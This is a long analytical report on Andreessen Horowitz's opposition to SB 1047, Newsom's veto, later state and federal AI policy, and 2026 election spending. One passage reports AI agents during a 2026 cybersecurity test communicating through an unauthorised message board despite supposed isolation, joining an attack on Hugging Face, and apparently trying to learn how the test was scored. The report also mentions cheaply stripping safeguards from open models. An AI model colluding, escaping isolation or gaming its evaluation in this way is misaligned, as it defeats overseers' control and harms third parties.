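Critics mainly complained that the bill would hurt startups. In its August letter, a16z (2024) said that even early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, citing as evidence that many had raised more than that. But the money a startup raises also pays for salaries, data and failed experiments, and the bill counted only the cost of computing for one model. A startup that raised $150 million and spent $90 million on computing for three models would have been well below the threshold.

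The letter also predicted that cheaper computing would soon bring many startups under the bill, but the cost threshold has the opposite effect. At the prices used above for Biden's order, a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If the price of computing halved, the same run would cost $70 million and the bill would no longer cover it. As a16z said, the bill would still have covered startups that spend hundreds of millions of dollars training frontier models, but very few of the companies it calls Little Tech do this.

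The firm's August letter said that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost, which was partly right at the time. The draft had no dollar minimum, but it covered only fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $42 million at the same prices. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum, as Calvin, a lawyer for one of the sponsors, describes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The letter was wrong to say that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The duties fell on developers, and a startup that made small changes to somebody else's model didn't count as one.

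Early drafts of SB 1047 required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. a16z warned that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgements about risk and might face charges for leaving something out. Midha said founders and academics risked "jail time". But perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, and the final bill created no new criminal liability.

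Midha's claim that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for dangerous purposes was false. The draft at the time required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. The final text required reasonable care, a standard courts have applied for centuries. His warning about academics was also wrong if it meant that the bill would impose duties on them directly, since no university was spending $100 million to train a model. The bill also proposed a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

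The firm had a better case on open models. It argued that the shutdown rule would amount to a ban because developers of open models can't recall copies. Wiener replied that the rule covered only models in the developer's control. That was his intent, but Ramaswamy pointed out that the draft applied this condition to modified copies, not to the original model. Brookings agreed that the wording was ambiguous, and the final text fixed it.

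Another obstacle to open models remained, because a developer had to consider what people might do to its model after release. Brookings noted that someone could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model could help build a weapon without its safeguards, releasing it openly would probably have been illegal, which is what supporters wanted. But a cautious company might also have kept a harmless model closed because its lawyers could not be sure how a jury would see it, and that would have hurt startups that build on free models. It is hard to say how often this would have happened, since the bill never took effect.

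The firm also claimed that developers would leave California. Wiener answered that moving would be pointless, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state. Ramaswamy objected that this wasn't in the draft, and that courts presume a state's laws apply only within its borders. But he also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened commerce between states, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer could escape it by moving to Texas.

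### The veto

Both houses passed the bill in late August by roughly three to one, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

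Some of Newsom's message resembles a16z's case. Midha had said that counting operations reveals little about a model's abilities, and the firm prefers rules that depend on use. But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. Midha, by contrast, wanted "zero liability at the model layer". Newsom's message also did not mention startups or open models, the firm's two main concerns.

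Alexander found the official reasons unbelievable. Supporters had limited the bill to large models because opponents demanded it, and he knew of nobody who wanted stricter rules for small ones. He thought politics mattered more, and pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021 and who lobbied against the bill. In his account, a16z was the loudest opponent but perhaps not the most influential. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. Casado, who led much of the firm's campaign, gave himself more credit. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) quotes him as saying that December that he "was actually driving the conversation". He probably was driving the public argument, but that is weak evidence about what moved the governor.

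The dispute also tested the bootleggers theory, which predicts that the biggest AI companies will support safety rules to keep out competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta, three of the supposed bootleggers, opposed SB 1047, as a16z did. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it, as did Anthropic after the amendments. Some large developers may still want weaker rules that they can help write.

### Marginal risk

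After the veto, Casado (2024) argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* that legislators should work out the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds, and leave existing software rules alone until research shows that such a risk exists. He noted that many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape".

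Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a dangerous toxin, and two succeed using textbooks and search engines. If all 1,000 start using an AI model and two still succeed, the model's marginal risk is zero, even though both people who succeeded used it. If five succeed, the marginal risk is three more successes a year, which is the most a rule on AI models could prevent.

SB 1047 already contained a version of this test, since its definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The two sides therefore agreed on much of the principle but disagreed about who should have to produce the evidence, and when. Casado wanted the research done before any rules were written. SB 1047 would have required developers to do much of that research themselves, by testing their models and keeping the results.

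Supporters replied that lawmakers have to judge future models as well as the ones people already use. In the toxin example, this year's model might add no attacks and next year's might add three. A legislature that waits to count those attacks will act late, especially if the model is open. Under SB 1047, more than two years would have passed between Wiener's first outline and the first possible fine. Wiener said that no publicly released model had reached the bill's threshold, so the safety record of GPT-2 and its early successors is weak evidence about the models he wanted to cover. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, which a later California State Assembly analysis quotes, described the dilemma fairly: early rules may turn out to be useless, but "waiting for stronger evidence of impending risk could leave society unprepared".

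Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they weren't novel, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Midha had predicted in 2024 that AI might add speed and scale to attacks but that the methods would stay the same. Many of the attackers used cheap open models, which a law for the most expensive models would hardly affect.

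The finding also shows that Casado's principle is too narrow. He defines marginal risk as "a new class of risk", which excludes even a large increase in ordinary attacks. It also excludes the three extra attacks in the toxin example, because people could already make toxins. Such increases still add harm, though they may call for better defences rather than rules on developers.

The other main piece of evidence concerns models acting without a malicious user. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn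 how OpenAI scored the test.

Midha had called worries of this kind "largely science fiction". Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so there would have been no one to punish under a law aimed at malicious users. The attack also happened during testing, in the stage of development that a16z wants the law to leave alone. It fell far short of a critical harm under SB 1047, and California has since sued OpenAI over it, so there was at least a company to hold responsible. But the attack is good evidence that the danger from development is real, and it supports the critics' case more strongly than the cyberattack figures support a16z's.

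### The "black box" claim

Testing matters so much to the critics partly because nobody can read a model's reasons directly. Anyone can inspect an open model's parameters, but these are billions of numbers, and seeing them is not enough to explain why the model gave a particular answer. Researchers call such a system a black box, and the field that tries to understand its inner workings is called interpretability.

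In November 2023, a few days after Biden's executive order, a16z sent the president an open letter that said AI's "black box" problem had been solved. Andreessen and Horowitz signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game Doom. The firm made the same claim in written evidence to a House of Lords committee. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reprints the passage. In it, the firm acknowledges that AI safety advocates often mention the black box, but says that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensures the integrity of open models.

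Interpretability researchers at the leading laboratories rejected this claim at once. Lovely quotes the head of Google DeepMind's team calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Casado and Carmack later admitted that it was false, and Carmack said he hadn't proofread the letter. Lovely complained that Casado still had it pinned to his Twitter profile months later. The error may have been careless rather than deceitful, but the firm had given the claim to two governments as a reason not to worry about open models, and any interpretability researcher could have corrected it beforehand.

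The problem remains unsolved. In 2025 Anthropic traced some of the steps its model Claude takes to plan a rhyme or do mental arithmetic, but reported that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. *If we don’t understand AI, how can we build it?*, a June 2026 blog post by the investor SignalFire, describes researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere as still struggling to map small parts of their models. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

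### The firm's interests

Lovely concludes that a16z chose profit over truth. The firm did have a lot at stake. Its August letter to Wiener said its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. They included OpenAI, one of the few developers that SB 1047 was likely to cover, and Mistral, a French maker of open models that Midha praised by name while arguing against the bill. Meta, where Andreessen is a director, was then the leading American publisher of open models and also opposed the bill. Although a16z claims to speak for Little Tech, it took the same position as several of the largest technology companies and had a financial interest in two of them.

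Some of these ties were hard for the public to see. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI, and Pelosi cited her when opposing the bill. Li's article didn't mention that a16z had invested in her startup, World Labs. Li may well have believed everything she wrote, and she was a prominent academic long before the investment, but readers should still have known about it.

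The firm replies that its funds run for about ten years, so it needs AI to be safe and the public to trust it. This gives a16z a reason to care about safety, since a disaster in the fifth year of a fund could ruin the companies it hopes to sell in the tenth. But the public has a stronger reason, because an investor can lose only what it has invested, while a catastrophe would also harm people who never invested. A firm that makes its money from a few big winners will also accept risks that the public might refuse.

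A conflict of interest doesn't make an argument wrong. Anyone can check whether SB 1047 covered a $50 million model by reading the bill. The firm's holdings also don't predict its position very well, since a16z had invested in xAI, whose owner supported the bill. The conflict matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how many founders would leave California, and it gives readers reason to look for evidence the firm left out. Casado partly accepted this when he told the December conference that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias", and that he should be one voice in the debate but not lead it.

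Opponents of the bill made the same accusation against Hendrycks, who held a stake in an AI company while his group sponsored SB 1047. He gave up the shares, worth about $20 million by Alexander's account. That made his motives easier to trust but did not change the merit of his arguments for the bill.

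## Influence on federal policy, state laws and elections

From January 2025 the federal government did much of what Andreessen and Horowitz had asked for, but that alone doesn't show that they caused it. Trump had promised at a rally in December 2023, seven months before they endorsed him, to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, argues in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that the industry's early spending on Trump brought clear "returns" in policy. But donors may back a politician because he already agrees with them. Better evidence comes from officials who describe the firm's part in particular decisions, and from cases where Trump's supporters disagreed with each other.

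### The Washington operation

a16z registered to lobby the federal government in 2023, at first mainly on crypto and defence procurement. Its disclosed spending was $950,000 that year and $1.8 million in 2024, according to The American Bazaar. It then almost doubled to $3.53 million in 2025, as Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026), in *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump*, reported for Bloomberg. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to corporate influence, counted $660,000 for the first quarter of 2026, which is below the 2025 average of about $880,000 a quarter.

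Those are unusual sums for a venture capital firm. For the first part of 2025, a16z reported $1.49 million, while its rival Sequoia reported $120,000. But Meta spent $26.29 million that year, according to the campaign group Issue One, and Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. If a16z has had more influence than these companies, it isn't because it spent more on lobbyists.

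Andreessen Horowitz's (a16z's) contacts probably matter more. McCune worked for the House committee that oversees banking and securities from 2019 to 2022, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)*. His colleague Colin Rom had advised the Food and Drug Administration. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported that the firm was regularly "the first outside call" for senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides considering moves that could affect AI companies. One former White House official told reporters Birnbaum and Seddiq that a16z could veto almost any AI proposal. The White House replied that only Trump has a veto, and McCune said much the same.

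The "veto" is almost certainly an exaggeration, since the firm later lost several fights it cared about. The claim about phone calls is more believable, because several current and former aides made it and it describes something they would have seen themselves.

Several people from a16z joined the government. Sriram Krishnan, a general partner for four years, was a senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026. Scott Kupor, a managing partner for more than sixteen years, became director of the Office of Personnel Management, and Peter Bowman-Davis, a former engineering fellow, was acting chief AI officer at the health department before he joined OpenAI. Kupor's agency manages federal employees and has little to do with AI rules. Krishnan's job was far more relevant, and congressional aides told Bloomberg that the firm's ties to him made them more willing to deal with its lobbyists. But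 an administration that wanted light regulation had good reason to hire people who agreed, so the appointments are stronger evidence that the firm had access to officials than that it changed their views.

### Trump's policy in 2025

Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office. The founders had asked for this change more plainly than any other, but he would very likely have made it without them.

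The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It encouraged open models and proposed to steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules, both of which suited a16z. But it also called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks, and it described the inner workings of those models as poorly understood, less than two years after a16z had told Biden that this problem was solved. Perault welcomed the plan's section on workers who lose their jobs to AI. In *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a 2026 conversation with McCune published by the firm, he said that Democrats shown that section without its cover would have thought the ideas were their own. The plan looks like the work of people who shared much of a16z's outlook but also had other concerns.

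The firm's influence is easiest to see in the executive order of December 2025, which directed the attorney general to sue states over AI laws and threatened to withhold federal funds from them. A person close to the White House told Birnbaum and Seddiq that a16z had helped draft the order. Birnbaum and Seddiq also noted that it echoed a legal argument the firm had been promoting, based on the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine that states may not burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law on the subject.

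Perault favours a test called Pike balancing, in which a judge weighs a state law's costs to the rest of the country against its benefits at home, and strikes the law down if the costs are "clearly excessive". Suppose an Illinois rule costs companies elsewhere $50 million a year and prevents $40 million of harm in Illinois. The costs are higher, but probably not clearly excessive, so the rule should survive. If it cost $500 million and prevented $10 million of harm, a challenger would have a good case. Perault wants judges to have better data for this comparison, and says the data could also save some laws. For AI safety rules, however, the data would tend to favour the challenger, because a company can add up its legal bills, while nobody can measure the value of preventing a disaster that may never happen. But the Supreme Court has been wary of such challenges, and in 2023 it upheld a California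 law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states.

The administration went against the manifesto on high-skilled immigration. In September 2025 Trump put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions. Google can pay that for an engineer it badly wants, but a startup with five employees usually can't, so few policies fit the founders' complaint about incumbents better.

### Preemption

The December order could start lawsuits and withhold funding, but it could not cancel a state law. Only a court or Congress can do that, and a16z wanted Congress to do it through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

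The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House put into Trump's tax bill in spring 2025. Republican governors, child safety groups and populist supporters of Trump opposed it, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. McCune later said that it "almost got done". That overstates how close it came, although two Republican senators had briefly agreed on a five-year version just before the vote. He and Perault think the public misunderstood the proposal. It would have left general laws in place, so a state could still have prosecuted someone who used AI to commit fraud. Perault said the firm would go further and let states pass fraud laws specifically about AI.

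Supporters tried again that December, with a provision in the annual defence bill. A senior Republican aide told Birnbaum and Seddiq that supporters called McCune before anyone else outside government. He helped to coordinate the effort with David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and the Republican leaders Steve Scalise and Ted Cruz. This is some of the best evidence that the firm took part in making policy rather than only applauding it. The attempt failed, which is also evidence that the firm's involvement could achieve little.

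A week after Trump signed his order, a16z published a proposal for a federal law. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* reported that the proposal would bar children under 13 from using AI without a parent's permission, make clear that existing criminal law covers crimes committed with AI, and set up a federal office to study AI's security capabilities. States would keep the power to punish harmful uses. Developers would have to publish some facts about their models, but a lobbyist for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, dismissed these as the most basic information. Two congressional aides told Bloomberg that leading Republicans had taken the proposal as a starting point for legislation.

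In 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations much like the firm's. They called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for preemption of state laws that place undue burdens on AI, while leaving states their ordinary police powers and control over zoning. Perault was pleased that they contained few rules on development. The similarity is consistent with the aides' account that a16z supplied a starting point, but McCune also credited Sacks, Krishnan and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who had similar views of their own.

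Congress had still not passed a preemption law in early December 2026. McCune said that Democrats wanted safety and disclosure duties for developers in return, and Perault said the firm would strongly oppose those duties. They define licensing broadly. Perault said "We hear that as licensing" about requiring developers of frontier models to reach a certain score on a government benchmark before release. He has a similar objection to voluntary certification that protects developers from lawsuits, because a startup that couldn't afford the process would compete without the protection.

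Birnbaum and Seddiq reported that Microsoft and Amazon had told lawmakers they were willing to compromise on federal standards, while a16z rejected any proposal with significant new duties on development. Ramaswamy gave the firm's usual reason, the cost of compliance for small companies. The disagreement shows that a16z is not just repeating Big Tech's position. But preemption needs some Democratic votes in the Senate, so the firm's refusal to compromise may have helped preserve the state laws it objects to.

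### The state laws after SB 1047

While Congress debated, three large states passed laws similar to SB 1047 but weaker. One was California's SB 53, which Wiener also wrote and Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. a16z opposed it, and the Revolving Door Project found that the firm had paid one California lobbying company $360,000 since 2025 to work on several AI bills, including lobbying against SB 53.

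Alex Bores, the state assembly member who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, had agreed to limit its strictest rules to the largest developers, and he asked a16z how to define a small one. By his account, the firm suggested any company with up to $50 billion a year in revenue from AI products. The American AI market generated about $41 billion in 2025, according to Campaign Legal Center, so that definition would have counted every American developer as small. It is hard to see this as a serious attempt to protect startups.

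Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much weaker version of the RAISE Act that December, after lobbying by a16z, OpenAI and others. The legislature had voted for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law caps them at $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Bores says a16z proposed a revenue threshold 100 times higher. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that a16z helped to found, spent more than $350,000 in New York against AI safety legislation. Because several large companies also lobbied to weaken the bill, nobody can say how much of the change was due to a16z.

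The firm's position on Illinois's SB 315 is unclear. An affiliate of Leading the Future, the super PAC that a16z's founders fund, publicly supported the bill, while the American Innovators Network criticised it. The Revolving Door Project quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who concluded that a16z was trying "to hedge its bets". The governor signed the bill in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required such audits two years earlier, from 2026.

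### The reversal of 2026

The administration's policy then changed direction. In spring 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company restricted access to it, and officials began to discuss a formal government review of new models. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* quotes Dean Ball, who wrote much of Trump's original AI policy, as saying that the direction of federal policy on frontier AI was now "worse than the direction of AI policy under the Biden administration". Andreessen had recently been telling podcast hosts that he was glad Biden's "ruinous" attacks on AI were over.

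The draft order would have let companies voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, when executives were already on their way to the ceremony. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Trump had received calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his White House post in March. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing, or that a later president would make it compulsory.

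That is a16z's argument almost word for word, but Kahn does not name Andreessen or Horowitz among the callers. Andreessen sits on Zuckerberg's board at Meta and McCune's team met Sacks often, so the firm may have been involved in the campaign. Without evidence that it was, the episode shows only that the callers and the firm agreed. It also shows that the president's AI policy could depend on who had spoken to him last, which is the central criticism in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

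On 2 June, twelve days after Trump scrapped the order, the White House released a version of it. The voluntary scheme that followed gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. The callers may have won the shorter period, but they hadn't stopped the testing. Others in Trump's coalition wanted more oversight. More than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter asking him to test and approve powerful models before release. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which drew on reporting by Politico, described three camps among his senior staff, only one of which wanted lighter rules to help the industry compete with China.

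Meanwhile, the government was controlling some models without any formal rule. The White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, which Kahn called "a kind of ad hoc licensing process". The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed that summer, and Ball argued that this amounted to licensing. By the end of June, Techdirt had run a headline saying that Trump "is shutting down AI".

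This was close to what a16z's founders said they had feared from Biden: a few large companies negotiating each release in private with the government. Horowitz had allowed for some regulation in the endorsement episode, where he said, "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." A model that can break into critical infrastructure arguably meets that standard. But a public rule that applies to everyone would be much better for startups than daily phone calls, and by opposing such rules the firm had helped leave officials with little besides those calls.

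### Money and the midterms

The firm's election spending began with crypto. a16z gave $47 million for the 2024 elections to Fairshake and its affiliates. Fairshake is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of crypto, according to Fortune (2025).

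Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, copied this model for AI. It supports light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. a16z also gave $47.5 million to the Fairshake network for 2026. By May, the firm and its founders had given more than $115.5 million, making them the biggest donors of the midterm elections, according to a New York Times analysis reported in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*.

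A super PAC can be useful to its donors without winning many races. A campaigner at Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, told Bloomberg that everyone he spoke to knew $100 million could be used against them. If a legislator drops a bill for that reason, election statistics won't show it. But the threat works only if legislators believe the money can end their careers.

The first big test was Bores's run for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that Public First, a rival network with heavy backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so although Leading the Future could claim to have punished the author of an AI law, the seat did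 not go to an opponent of regulation. Bores lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much, which makes it doubtful that the money decided the race.

After that both networks became cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, as did Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, so the network won none of the three competitive general election races that Gage (2026) counted in *The AI factions*. In Florida, Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading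 the Future, beat a Republican backed by Public First.

Fairshake's results show how much a success rate depends on the choice of races. A spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

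Groups that favour AI regulation outspent Leading the Future and its allies by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage's figures from federal filings up to 6 November. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, although Sledge noted that it had barred the use of its money on elections. The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of its Republicans lost. Two smaller groups attack candidates friendly to the industry, and all eleven of their targets lost. Most of those targets were Republicans, however, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so these groups would have had a good record even if their advertising had done nothing. The Democratic gains also account for some of Leading the Future's losses.

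Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and says it is planning for 2028. The winners Public First supported included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. He will take over Pelosi's San Francisco seat in January and vote on any preemption bill that reaches the House.
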